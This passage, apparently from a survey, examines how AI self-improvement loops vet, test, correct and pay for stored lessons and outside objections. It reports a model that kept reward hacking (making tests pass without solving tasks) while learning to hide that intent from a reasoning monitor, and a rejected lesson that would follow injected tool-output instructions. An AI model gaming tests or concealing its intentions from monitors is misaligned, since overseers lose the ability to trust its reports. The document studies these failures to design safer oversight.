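One check is to have several models vote on each lesson before it enters the memory. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a vote designed to prevent the Self-Confirmation Trap, in which an agent makes an error and then stores a lesson that endorses or excuses it. For example, an agent tries to pay for a booking change with a certificate and the airline's system refuses. The agent wrongly concludes that it took the steps in the wrong order, and stores advice to reorder them and try again instead of an accurate record of the failure.

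Their method, Execute–Distill–Verify, uses three models from different developers:

1. Two of the models each do the task twice, without seeing each other's work.
2. The third model compares the four attempts with the task's rules and the responses from the tools, then proposes one to three lessons.
3. The two models that did the task review each proposed lesson separately, using the same evidence. The lesson enters the memory only if both approve it.

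Nobody gives the models the correct answers. Once the memory is complete, it stops changing, and a single agent consults it while working.

In their main tests, Zhu and colleagues reused the tasks that had built the memory. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the agent succeeded 86.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% without a memory and 82.3% with one from the strongest rival method, in which one model attempts each task four times and compares its attempts. When the researchers built and tested the memory on separate tasks from the same three industries, the new method scored 85.1% and the rival 81.1%. Plain self-reflection, in which an agent stores lessons from a single attempt without checking them, scored 77.7% on reused tasks but only 76.5% on new ones, almost the same as the score without a memory.

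Three annotators then read stored lessons from retail tasks on which at least one attempt had failed, without knowing which method had produced each lesson. They judged that 5.0% of the lessons from Execute–Distill–Verify endorsed an error, compared with 11.0% for the rival method and 22.0% for plain self-reflection. Because the drop from 11.0% to 5.0% is between two different methods, it doesn't isolate the vote's effect on one memory. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many lessons the annotators read, so the margin of error is unknown.

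A separate comparison isolates the vote. The researchers took one pool of proposed lessons, 80% of them correct according to human labels, and applied several rules to it. Scaled to 100 lessons, the results were:

| Rule | Right lessons kept, of 80 | Wrong lessons kept, of 20 | Share of kept lessons that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Reviewer A approves | 72 | 8 | 90% |
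| Reviewer B approves | 70 | 6 | 92% |
| Both approve | 66 | 2 | 96.5% |
| Keep 68 at random | 54 | 14 | 80% |

Requiring both reviewers to approve a lesson rejects about 18 of the 20 wrong lessons, but also rejects about 14 of the 80 right ones. The second vote helps because the reviewers rarely approved the same wrong lessons. Reviewer A approved 40% of them and reviewer B 32%, so if their mistakes were independent, both would approve about 13%. Both approved 12%. Two reviewers who tended to make the same mistakes would let through many more.

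Each rejection is an objection to a lesson, so the acceptance rule applies to it. About 18 of the 32 rejections (55%) were right. If losing a right lesson did twice as much harm as keeping out a wrong one did good, this filter would do more harm than good overall. Adding reviewer B to reviewer A removes 12 more lessons, only about 6 of which are wrong.

The filter seems to have helped a little in the experiment. Success on the revisited retail tasks was 87.1% without the vote and 88.6% with it. The reviewers had instructions to reject anything obvious, vague or repetitive, so many of the correct lessons they rejected may have had little value. But a similar vote raised the rival method's score only from 86.0% to 86.4%, and none of these scores is reported with a margin of error.

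### Deleting a lesson or correcting it

Accepting an objection doesn't settle what to do with its lesson. Zhu and colleagues selected new retail tasks for which the memory returned a lesson that people had confirmed was wrong. They ran the agent 60 times with the wrong lesson, 60 times without it and 60 times with a corrected version.

| Lesson | The same error recurred | The task succeeded |
|---|---|---|
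| Left as it was | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

The agent made the error in 30% of the runs even without the lesson. Deleting bad advice leaves the tendency that produced it in place, but a correction can work against that tendency.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) reports a small experiment that helps estimate *g* and *h*. An agent attempting the same 30 tasks in each condition succeeded on 23% with no stored skills, 40% with useful skills and 20% with wrong skills for the same situations.

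On these figures, deleting a wrong skill gains 3 points and deleting a useful one loses 17, so deletion helps on average only if more than 17/20, or 85%, of the objections are right. Replacing a wrong skill with a useful one gains 20 points and replacing a useful skill with a wrong one loses 20, so the threshold for replacement is 50%, provided that each right objection comes with a useful replacement.

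The 3 points amount to a single task, so the 85% is very uncertain. If removing a wrong lesson gained 15 points, as it did for Zhu and colleagues, the threshold for deletion would be 17/32, or 53%. Even so, both experiments support asking objectors for a correction, not just a complaint. If an objector can't supply one, the system could give the lesson less weight instead of deleting it, as LUCID does when it lowers the score of a suspect memory.

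### Testing a lesson before keeping it

Zhu and colleagues' reviewers only read records of finished work, so they could fail to catch a lesson that sounds right but fails in practice. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution, a method that tests each lesson. Every proposed lesson must specify when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what result to expect and how a program can check that result. The system then turns the lesson on temporarily and compares the agent's results with and without it.

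The default test uses 40 cases. The lesson should help in 8 of them. Another 16 are designed to break it, for example with requests that look similar but need different treatment. The last 16 are archived tasks that the agent can already do. The system keeps the lesson only if it raises the average score on the first group by at least 3 percentage points, fails on no more than 5% of the second, and lowers the average score on the third by no more than 1 point. One failure in 16 is already 6%, so the lesson must pass all 16 cases in the second group.

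One of the three proposed lessons was that an agent booking a round trip should select the round-trip option first, fill in both dates, and check that both flights were present before paying. The lesson passed, and the system kept it.

Another lesson was to edit the existing calendar entry whenever a user mentioned rescheduling. It helped on the intended tasks but failed 3 of 16 attempts to break it, because it also affected requests to add a second event, cancel one or change only a reminder. The system narrowed the lesson to cases where exactly one event matches and the user explicitly asks to change its time. The gain fell from 10.4 to 7.6 points, but the failures disappeared, so the system kept the narrower version.

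The third lesson was to follow urgent instructions in a tool's output without checking them against the user's request. This saved time on some tasks, but the lesson failed in 5 of the 16 attempts to break it, which included prompt injections. The system rejected the lesson because no narrower condition separated the cases where it helped from those where it failed.

In one run, the method kept 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected 101 that had shown a large enough gain on the first group of cases but failed an average of 23% of the attempts to break them. A system that judged lessons only by whether they helped on similar tasks would have stored all 101.

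Tang and colleagues' full method tests lessons on cases designed to break them and has a program judge the results. Of the lessons it kept, 3.6% later harmed performance on held-out cases. The share was 10.6% without the test cases, and 9.4% when a language model judged the results instead of a program. So most of the benefit depends on a reliable way to check results, which many tasks lack.

Sixteen cases are also a fairly weak test. A lesson that fails on 10% of such cases will pass all 16 about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶). The system therefore keeps counting a lesson's failures after accepting it, and stops using the lesson if it fails too often.

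The same procedure could settle an objection to a lesson already in the memory. The system would test the old lesson and the proposed correction on the same cases, including the one that prompted the objection, and keep whichever did better. A false objection would usually lose this comparison, however convincing it sounded.

### Keeping records instead of rules

Deleting a bad lesson may not remove its influence. Suppose a shopping agent wrongly learns that it must log out before changing a delivery address. It logs out in its next 20 tasks, which succeed anyway. Someone objects, and the system deletes the rule. Later the agent reviews its successful tasks, notices that it logged out every time and writes the rule again.

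Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. Their method, Anti-Persistence, stores only what the agent did and how each task ended. When a new task arrives, the agent finds records of similar ones. It can use them directly or derive temporary advice from them about which actions to copy, how to plan the task, or which mistakes to avoid. It picks among these options by how well each has worked on similar tasks, and discards any advice afterwards.

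Wang and colleagues tested Anti-Persistence with three open models on three benchmarks: household tasks, online shopping and elementary science. After ten rounds of learning, it succeeded on 59.9% of new tasks on average. An agent that stored records and used them without deriving advice scored 53.5%, one that stored only derived rules scored 49.0%, and one that stored both scored 49.3%.

These designs differ in several ways, so a more informative comparison is one where the agent derived advice in the same way but either discarded it or kept it for later tasks.

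| Model and benchmark | Advice discarded | Advice kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household tasks | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Keeping the advice was harmful in all four cases, though less so with Qwen. The evidence that errors lead to further errors is weaker. In most of the settings that Wang and colleagues examined, rules derived from a suspect rule were more likely to be suspect themselves. But a rule counted as suspect if the agent had done worse on tasks where it retrieved that rule, and those tasks may just have been harder. Anti-Persistence doesn't fully prevent errors from being passed on, because actions shaped by bad advice stay in the records.

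These results seem to contradict those of the two earlier methods, whose agents did better with stored rules than without them. Screening may explain the difference, since most of the rules in Wang and colleagues' comparisons entered the memory unchecked. When they had GPT-5.5 approve each new rule, the success of the rules-only memory on one shopping test rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when they added the approved rules to Anti-Persistence as a permanent layer, its success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. One model's approval was not enough to make a rule worth storing, and nobody has tested whether rules that survive Tang and colleagues' cases would do better as a permanent layer.

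If a loop does store rules, a reasonable compromise is to store the evidence with them. Each entry could hold the lesson, when it applies, the records that support it, any objections to it and any test results. If the system later finds that it accepted a false objection, it can undo the resulting changes and look for other lessons derived from the same mistake.

### Outside checks in a live service

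A false objection can do more lasting damage when its lesson goes into the model's weights, where nobody can find and delete it. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that stores lessons this way at Keeta, a food-delivery business owned by Meituan. Keeta wanted to replace GPT-5.4 in customer service with its own 31-billion-parameter model, which would keep learning from its failures.

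An outside frontier model reads the in-house model's conversations with customers and looks for failures. It is shown what the customer, the agent and the tools did, but not which model was responsible or any earlier scores. A separate review challenges each suspected failure, and only the failures it confirms are used in training.

The outside model then looks for the cause. If a broken tool or an unclear procedure caused the failure, staff fix that instead of training on the case, because training on it would teach the model to work around the problem.

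For a real model error, the outside model finds the first wrong decision and proposes the smallest repair that the agent could have justified at that moment. Suppose a tool reported only that a courier had not collected an order, and the agent told the customer that the food was still being prepared. The repair can remove that claim, but it can't mention an order status that became known later, since this would teach the model to assert things it can't know. An independent verifier must approve the repair using the policy in force at the time of the conversation, because an objection based on current refund rules may be wrong under the earlier ones.

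The in-house model then answers again from the point of its error. A frozen copy of the same model reads the conversation too, but also sees the diagnosis and the repair. Training moves the model towards its informed copy by reducing

$$\sum_v q(v)\,\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

where *p*(*v*) is the probability the model gives to the next token *v* and *q*(*v*) is the copy's. The sum covers the copy's 32 most likely tokens and is zero when the two models agree on them.

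Training on the objections proved as easy to get wrong as choosing them, because a model can learn the wrong thing even from well-chosen objections. With the informed copy, the model passed 94.1% of simulated cases. When Jiang and colleagues instead trained it to imitate the repairs word for word, training collapsed. When they trained it to prefer each repair to the original error, it began handing customers over to human staff immediately and passed only 15.1% of cases.

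Before a new version replaces the old one, it must score at least as well in simulated conversations and in an inspection of those conversations. It must then perform comparably to GPT-5.4 with real customers, and a person must approve the release.

Over five rounds, the share of inspected conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. The same inspection procedure found the failures used in training and scored the new versions, though on different cases, so the model may partly have learned to avoid what it detects. Customer satisfaction, a more independent measure, went from 4.6 percentage points below GPT-5.4's to 1.7 points above it in the latest period. Accuracy in the simulations rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%.

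CARE is good evidence that a loop with outside checks can improve a commercial system over several rounds. It is weaker evidence about which checks matter, because the experiments that removed or changed a component varied the training method, not the checks.

### Resisting good objections

A sound objection is useless if the system doesn't act on it. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the one behind CARE, tested whether models act on sound objections under nearly ideal conditions. When a model failed to solve a problem, a second model that knew the correct answer, and often the full solution, explained what had gone wrong without giving the answer away. The first model had up to ten rounds to get it right.

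Every model stopped short of the accuracy it would have reached by using all the feedback. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. On a set of competition mathematics problems, even the best models ended 15 to 25 percentage points below that level. On some multiple-choice questions, models kept returning to one or two options after feedback that those options were wrong.

The researchers had another model classify the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 never solved. Depending on the version and the test, it attributed between 62.8% and 100% of these failures to the solver not using clear and accurate feedback. Its labels agreed with human labels in 96% of the cases they checked. Neither the solver's confidence, its familiarity with the subject, nor the number of steps in the problem explained the resistance to feedback. Different models also got stuck on different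 questions.

"Resistance" may be too strong a word for some of this, since a model can understand an objection and still be unable to do the corrected step. On an artificial task with unfamiliar multiplication rules, no model got above 20% even after ten rounds. These models are well over a year old, and newer ones may respond better.

Detailed objections worked much better than bare ones. On the competition problems, explanations raised Llama-4-Maverick's final accuracy 26.7 points above what it reached when told only that its answer was wrong. The solver also solved more problems when it generated 25 new answers and discarded any it had already tried, though it still fell short of the target.

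Models tend to rate their own work more favourably, so they might be especially likely to resist objections to it. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested this with drafts that broke a simple instruction, such as including a certain word. A program confirmed that a proposed edit fixed the problem without breaking any other instruction the program could check. The model that wrote the draft then decided in the same conversation whether to accept the edit, and a different model decided separately in a new conversation.

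Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the good edits, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference is −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to 2.7), so the test did not detect that models resist good edits more when the draft is their own. The test used four low-cost or mid-level models, and the outside models rejected between 9% and 44% of the edits, depending on which model had written the draft.

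Some of the authors' rejections may have been justified. In 38 of 39 cases, the author objected to a flaw in the edit rather than simply preferring its own version. One edit added a required name to a limerick but spoiled the rhyme scheme, which the program didn't check. A loop should record why the system refused an objection, because that reason may itself be a valid objection.

### Giving in to bad objections

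Guey and Bougault's models accepted about four-fifths of the edits, but every edit in the main test was good, so a model that accepted every edit would have scored 100%. Their study therefore can't distinguish good judgement from deference, and a deferential system will store false objections in its memory.

How an objection is presented affects how easily a model gives in to it. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) found that models were more likely to endorse a counterargument when a user raised it as a reply than when they compared both answers side by side. Detailed reasoning made models more likely to agree, even when the conclusion was wrong, and casual feedback swayed them more easily than a formal critique. A user's wrong suggestion had a similar effect in the search experiments with fictional worlds.

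This makes an ordinary conversation a poor place to settle an objection. It is safer to show the existing lesson and the proposed correction to a judge in a new session, unlabeled and in random order. The judge should see the evidence for each version as well as the arguments. Detailed feedback helps a system correct itself when the feedback is right, but detail also makes wrong feedback more persuasive. The loop should therefore establish that an objection is right before it gives the system a full explanation.

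A team can measure resistance and deference together by mixing objections it knows to be right with ones it knows to be wrong. In the earlier formula, resistance lowers *c*, the share of right objections that the system accepts, and deference raises *d*, the share of wrong ones it accepts. Suppose half of the objections are right. If the system accepts 85% of both kinds, only half of its corrections are right, the same share as if it had accepted every objection. If it accepts 85% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, 81% of its corrections are right. Instructions to be more open to criticism can raise both *c* and *d*, and a team can detect this only by testing with both kinds of objection.

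### Objections that teach concealment

Even when an objection is right and the system accepts it, training can teach the wrong behavior. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks where it could take shortcuts, such as making the tests pass without solving the problem. They then added a penalty for written reasoning that revealed an intention to take one. After enough training, the model still took shortcuts but had learned to hide its intentions, so anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the objection had worked.

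If a penalty depends on what a model's reasoning contains, the model can avoid it either by not taking the shortcut or by taking it without writing about it. Both work equally well, so training may reinforce whichever the model happens to try. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend against putting strong training pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning.

The problem could also arise indirectly. Suppose a reviewer reads a model's reasoning, finds an admitted shortcut and objects to the finished work. If the loop then penalises that work, the model again does better by not mentioning the shortcut in its reasoning, even though the penalty formally applies to the work.

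It is safer to base penalties on what the system did, such as the files it changed, the tests it skipped or the result of running its program. The team can still read the system's reasoning to find problems worth investigating, as long as admitting a shortcut doesn't make a penalty more likely. The team can also search a random sample of finished work for shortcuts without looking at the reasoning, then check what share of them the system mentioned in its reasoning. If that share falls from one round to the next, the loop may be training the system to hide its shortcuts.

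## Deciding when an outside objection is worth its cost

Checking an objection takes time even if the objection is wrong, and a correct one adds nothing if the system would have found the error anyway. A team can compare sources of objections by their cost per new valid lesson, which is the cost of raising and checking the objections divided by the number of valid lessons that the loop would not have found by itself.

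Let *r* be the cost of raising one objection and *k* the cost of checking it. If *p* is the share of objections that are right, *u* is the share of the right ones that are new to the loop, and each of those yields one lesson, the cost per new valid lesson is

$$C = \frac{r + k}{p\,u}$$

Suppose source A charges $0.10 per objection and is right 10% of the time, while source B charges $5 and is right 60% of the time. Half of each source's correct objections are new. A checker's time costs $1 a minute.

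| How the loop checks each objection | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| A person spends 30 seconds | $12 | $18 |
| A person spends 5 minutes | $102 | $33 |
| A program filters first, then a person spends 5 minutes on what remains | $23 | $29 |

Source A is cheaper only if a check takes less than about 53 seconds. The last row adds a filter that costs $0.05 per objection and passes 90% of the right objections and 10% of the wrong ones. The filter makes source A the better choice again, so a team should see what it can check automatically before paying for a more precise source.

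In the 900-session experiment, 27.5% of GPT-5.4's findings matched a planted error when it saw only the work, so each match came with about 2.6 other findings to check. In the first run, 29 of GPT-5.4's 64 matches were errors that Opus's own review had missed. At these rates, there are about eight findings to check for each error Opus missed. Some unmatched findings may have been real errors that nobody planted, which would lower that number. *When Does a Second Model Help?* recorded token counts only for the Gemini reviewers, so it gives no price per error found.

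### What drives the cost of each method

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, measured the price of short verdicts, such as which of two answers is better. A thousand verdicts cost $0.044 with JEV, a model that returns only a choice and its probabilities, and $12.18 with GPT-6 Astra. If a person's time costs $1 a minute, one minute costs as much as about 80 GPT-6 Astra verdicts. Having a model review a long document costs more than a short verdict, but human checking can still easily make up most of the total cost.

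| Method | Main cost of raising objections | Main cost of checking them | Measured figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial probing | Training the attacker and running many attempts | Low if a program can recognise a failure | For one defence, up to 240 attempts per training example and 18 hours of training on 16 high-end processors |
| Review by another model | Model calls, which grow with the length of the work | Sorting real errors from false objections | $0.04 to $12 per 1,000 short verdicts; about 2.6 other findings per match |
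| Contradicting retrieval | Extra searches and reading the results | Judging whether a document is reliable and relevant | Two or three extra searches and one model call per answer in CounterRefine |
| Human reviewers | Recruitment and hours of work | Following up objections that only a few people raise | About ten ratings before X can show a Community Note |

None of these figures measures the cost per new valid lesson, and their units differ, so a team can't use them to rank the methods. To compare the methods, it has to run each one on a sample of its own work and record the checking time as well as the fees.

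### Choosing which cases to send

Calling an outside source on every case is rarely affordable, so a loop needs triggers. One is a plateau, when further rounds stop producing gains. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) gives a precise rule for a loop that trains a model on new data each round. If the score changes from $S_{t-1}$ to $S_t$ after the loop adds an amount $d_t$ of data, the return is

$$M_t = \frac{S_t - S_{t-1}}{d_t}$$

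The loop smooths these returns over time and detects a plateau when every recent value is below a set threshold. It then analyzes its failures in more detail, or adds harder or related tasks. With a similar amount of data, this loop averaged 73.7 across eight benchmarks, compared with 66.4 for a loop that used only the overall score. It did not use an outside objector, so the result supports looking for new evidence at a plateau but doesn't favor any particular source of that evidence. The rule also needs a score from outside the system, because a lenient self-grader can show steady progress while the same errors remain.

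Disagreement between sources is another trigger. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) has a second model read the first model's answer and measures how improbable the wording is under the second model. A high value can flag an answer that the first model gave with complete certainty. But the second model may make the same mistake. In a small test on 46 science questions, Ding found that when GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared a wrong answer, both usually gave it consistently. The overlap could have been chance, but neither model's confidence nor comparing the two models' answers would have flagged those errors.

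A loop should also send cases where an error would be expensive. If *w* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *s* the chance that the source corrects it and *H* the harm from leaving it, an outside check is worthwhile when

$$w\,s\,H > r + k$$

Suppose the outside source corrects half of all errors. A payment instruction with a 1% chance of a $5,000 error justifies spending up to $25 on an objection, while a film recommendation with a 30% chance of wasting $1 justifies up to 15 cents. The loop should therefore check the payment instruction, even though it is much more likely to be right than the recommendation. These figures leave out the harm from false corrections, which the acceptance rule covers.

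### Why confident answers need random checks

Systems most often request an outside objection when the model's confidence is low. This works when there is some sign that the model lacks the answer, but a blind spot gives no such sign, so it doesn't lower the model's confidence.

Some models' stated confidence barely varies. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on users' devices and found that its stated confidence averaged about 99%. Asking the same question five times and comparing the answers detected errors better, but this method can't detect a false belief that produces the same answer every time.

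Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 200 with low confidence and 800 with high confidence. Of these, 80 low-confidence answers and 40 high-confidence answers are wrong. Sending only the low-confidence answers to an outside source would miss all 40 high-confidence errors, however good the source is. If a program also picks 5% of the high-confidence answers at random, the source checks 40 more answers and should find about two errors. Each sampled answer represents 20, so two errors suggest about 40 among all the high-confidence answers.

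That estimate is rough after one round, but it improves as the sample grows. If a blind spot affects a share *f* of the confident answers, the chance that *n* random cases include at least one example is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

A random sample of 40 answers has a 55% chance of including at least one error from a blind spot that affects 2% of answers, and a sample of 160 has a 96% chance. The source of objections must also detect the error, so the sample should go to the source whose errors overlap least with the system's. The system shouldn't choose the sample, because it could leave out the kinds of work it wrongly rates as safe. The results also give a better value of *w* for each kind of task than the system's stated confidence does.

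### Escalating from cheap judges to expensive ones

A loop can lower its costs by asking a cheap judge first and escalating only the uncertain cases to a more expensive one. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) tested this approach on predicting which of two answers people would prefer. They found that models' own probabilities overstated how often people would agree with them, so they showed the model examples of different people's choices, asked it to judge as each person would, and measured its confidence by how much these simulated judgments agreed.

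To set the thresholds, they compared the judges' choices with human choices on a few hundred cases. They started with a very strict threshold and lowered it as long as a cautious estimate of the disagreement with people stayed within a chosen limit. If no judge in the cascade was confident enough, the system gave no verdict.

On conversations with chatbots, GPT-4 alone agreed with people 77.8% of the time. A cascade that ended with GPT-4 reached 80.2% agreement at 21.5% of the cost, but gave a verdict on only 77.6% of the cases. A cascade of weaker models reached 80.3% agreement at 12.6% of the cost, with verdicts on 68.3% of the cases. These savings don't account for the remaining cases, and if people had to decide those, their time could cost far more than the model fees saved.

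The method guarantees a chosen level of agreement with people, with high probability, provided that new cases resemble the ones used to set the thresholds. But the guarantee covers only average agreement, so a cascade that agrees with people 80% of the time could still be wrong about every case of one rare kind. It also doesn't protect against errors that people make too.

Li and colleagues tested a cascade with much newer models. JEV judged each pair of answers in both orders, and GPT-6 decided any pair where JEV's average confidence was below a threshold. The first two rows use a threshold of 0.9, set in advance. The last row reports a live test on two new sets of tasks, with stricter thresholds based on 100 labelled pairs from each set.

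| Test | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Sent to GPT-6 | Share of GPT-6's fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, mostly ordinary preferences | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench, difficult reasoning and code | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| Two new sets of tasks | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

The cascade saved the most where the first judge was accurate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision models such as JEV, notes that a first judge near chance escalates 90% to 100% of cases, which removes the saving. A first judge can also be confidently wrong, and those errors are not escalated. JEV was wrong in 7.9% of its confident verdicts when the wrong answer was written more elaborately, compared with 1.5% when the right answer was written more elaborately. A system trained to please its judges could learn to write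 elaborate wrong answers.

An expensive judge may make the same mistakes as a cheap one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined JEV's most confident errors. Other language models repeated 96.0% of those verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Cascades that started with JEV beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. Escalation among similar models therefore mainly makes judging cheaper and does little to raise *u*, the share of correct objections that are new to the loop.

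Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, shows mathematically why confidence can be accurate and still be a poor guide to escalation. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the accuracies of the cheap and expensive models. Let $A_1$ be the chance that the cheap model's confidence is higher on a question it gets right than on one it gets wrong, and let $A_2$ be the same chance for questions the expensive model gets right and wrong. The gain over escalating the same number of questions at random, averaged over all possible numbers, is

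$$\pi_1(1-\pi_1)\left(A_1 - \tfrac12\right) - \pi_2(1-\pi_2)\left(A_2 - \tfrac12\right)$$

Suppose the accuracies are 60% and 80%, and $A_1$ is 0.8. If the cheap model's confidence is unrelated to the expensive model's errors, $A_2$ is 0.5 and the gain is 7.2 percentage points. If both models tend to get the same questions wrong, $A_2$ might also be 0.8, and the gain falls to 2.4 points. Much of the money then goes to questions that the expensive model also gets wrong.

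Bouchard tested cascades drawn from eight models on five benchmarks. Two-model cascades beat the best single model at the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 points. Allowing more than two models did not improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and it never added more than 0.43 points. Most of the models were older, but the result is still a good reason to follow two model judges with a different kind of evidence, such as a test or a person, rather than a third model.

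### When people can't keep up

Escalating to people works only if they have time to check what arrives. A clear case of overload is curl, an open-source data transfer tool used on billions of devices and maintained by a small group. The project used to pay people who reported security flaws. In early 2026 it received seven reports in 16 hours, and none of the 20 it had received so far that year described a real vulnerability, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. Some described ordinary bugs, so the maintainers couldn't ignore them.

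Before the curl project ended its payments, its leader, Daniel Stenberg, tried other ways to discourage careless AI-written reports. According to LWN, he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little.

As reports improved, their volume became a harder problem. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that junk reports had stopped being a problem and that 15% to 16% of reports described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI. But reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, and nearly all involved AI. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. In his weekly email of 18 May 2026, Stenberg described 18 reports arriving within 24 hours. Two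 years earlier, curl had taken two months to receive that many.

The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. Stenberg (2026) called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while, because it let them rest and return to neglected work. In October, with reports still arriving in large numbers, they began handling the less serious ones in public so more people could help.

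In November, an Anthropic service that scans open-source code sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg reports that the maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the last proposed a fix that would have introduced the vulnerability it described. So 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem, but there were eight other reports for every confirmed vulnerability. Stenberg considered the problems more theoretical than the ones users report, and 11 of the bugs were still unfixed when he wrote about them.

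The same service had earlier found one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in years, which could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. A simple count of valid lessons would give that discovery the same weight as an obscure bug. A team should weight lessons by the harm they prevent. Otherwise, a source could look worthwhile because it finds many errors that hardly matter.

A self-improvement loop can produce objections even faster than curl's reporters did. If it raises 200 a day and each takes a person 15 minutes to check, that is 50 hours of work a day. Four people who each spend six hours a day checking would fall another 26 hours behind every day. The loop should send only as many objections as its checkers have time for, and rank them by the harm they could prevent per minute of checking. It can also merge duplicates and ask for a short summary and a way to reproduce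 the problem. Stenberg found that AI-written reports had become good at reproducing problems but were nearly always too long. The loop should also reserve some of the checkers' time for the random sample, because a ranking by expected harm would otherwise exclude the confident answers where nobody expects an error.

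## Measuring whether the system learned more than it would have alone

A low cost per lesson matters little if the lessons don't change what the system can do. To check, a team has to remove the outside source and compare the system with copies that tried to improve without it.

### Three kinds of gain

A system may give better answers only while the objector is present. In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter model revise its answers to questions in biology, chemistry and law. When the model could see a checklist of what a good answer needed, 57.1% of its revisions satisfied every item, compared with 28.4% without the checklist.

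A system may also become more reliable at tasks it could already do occasionally. A model that used to solve a problem in 2 of 100 attempts and now solves it in 60 has improved a great deal. But it could already find the right answer sometimes, so it might have made the same progress through more practice, without any outside source.

Widening is a lasting gain in kinds of task the system could not do before, and it holds on new cases after the outside source is removed. It is the strongest reason to use an outside source, but also the hardest to demonstrate, because one failed attempt doesn't show that the system can't do a task.

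### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual measure of reach is pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is right. A tester could make *k* attempts and see whether any succeeds, but the result would vary a lot from run to run. A steadier method is to make a larger number of attempts, *n*, count the *c* right ones, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

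The fraction is the share of all sets of *k* attempts that contain no right answer. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a problem and one is right. Of the 252 ways to choose five attempts, 126 leave out the right one, so pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 0.5. The tester does this for every problem and averages the results.

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@*k* with a large *k* comes closer to measuring reach. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2% on that problem and a pass@256 of 99%. Training that raises the success rate from 2% to 60% therefore adds 58 points to pass@1 and almost nothing to pass@256, whereas raising it from 0% to 2% adds only 2 points to pass@1 but 99 to pass@256.

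A high pass@256 can come from luck. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics contest often used as a benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines the reasoning behind right answers to problems that models rarely solved. On a set of grade-school problems, an untrained model reasoned soundly at least once for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME it did so for five of six, and a seventh case was too unclear to classify. Guessing was therefore uncommon, but a tester should repeat the check on any new benchmark.

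A model with a pass@256 of zero may still be able to solve the problem. If its chance of success is 0.2% per attempt, it will fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time, and may then succeed on a second run without having learned anything. Pass@256 also counts a success even if nothing can pick the right answer out of the 256. A loop with a program to check answers can find these rare successes and train on them, but a patient asking one medical question can't tell which answer is right.

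### A trial with three arms

A sound trial starts with identical copies of the system and gives them the same tasks for the same number of rounds. In the first arm, the system reviews its own work. In the second, it does the same but gets extra computing power, equal to what the outside source uses, for more attempts or more rounds of training. In the third, the outside source raises objections to the system's work. If that source is a person, the team can match the second and third arms by spending as much on the extra computing power as it pays the person.

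Without a comparison arm that gets the same extra computation but no objections, the team can't tell whether the objections helped or the system just had more practice. For example, most of the apparent benefit of debate between models disappeared when debate was compared with a vote among the same number of answers.

When training ends, the team removes the source of objections from every arm, lets each copy of the system keep its weights and stored notes, and tests all the copies on new kinds of task. New cases of a familiar kind are not enough. Revisited tasks are an even weaker test, because in an earlier experiment plain self-reflection seemed to help on them but did almost nothing on new tasks.

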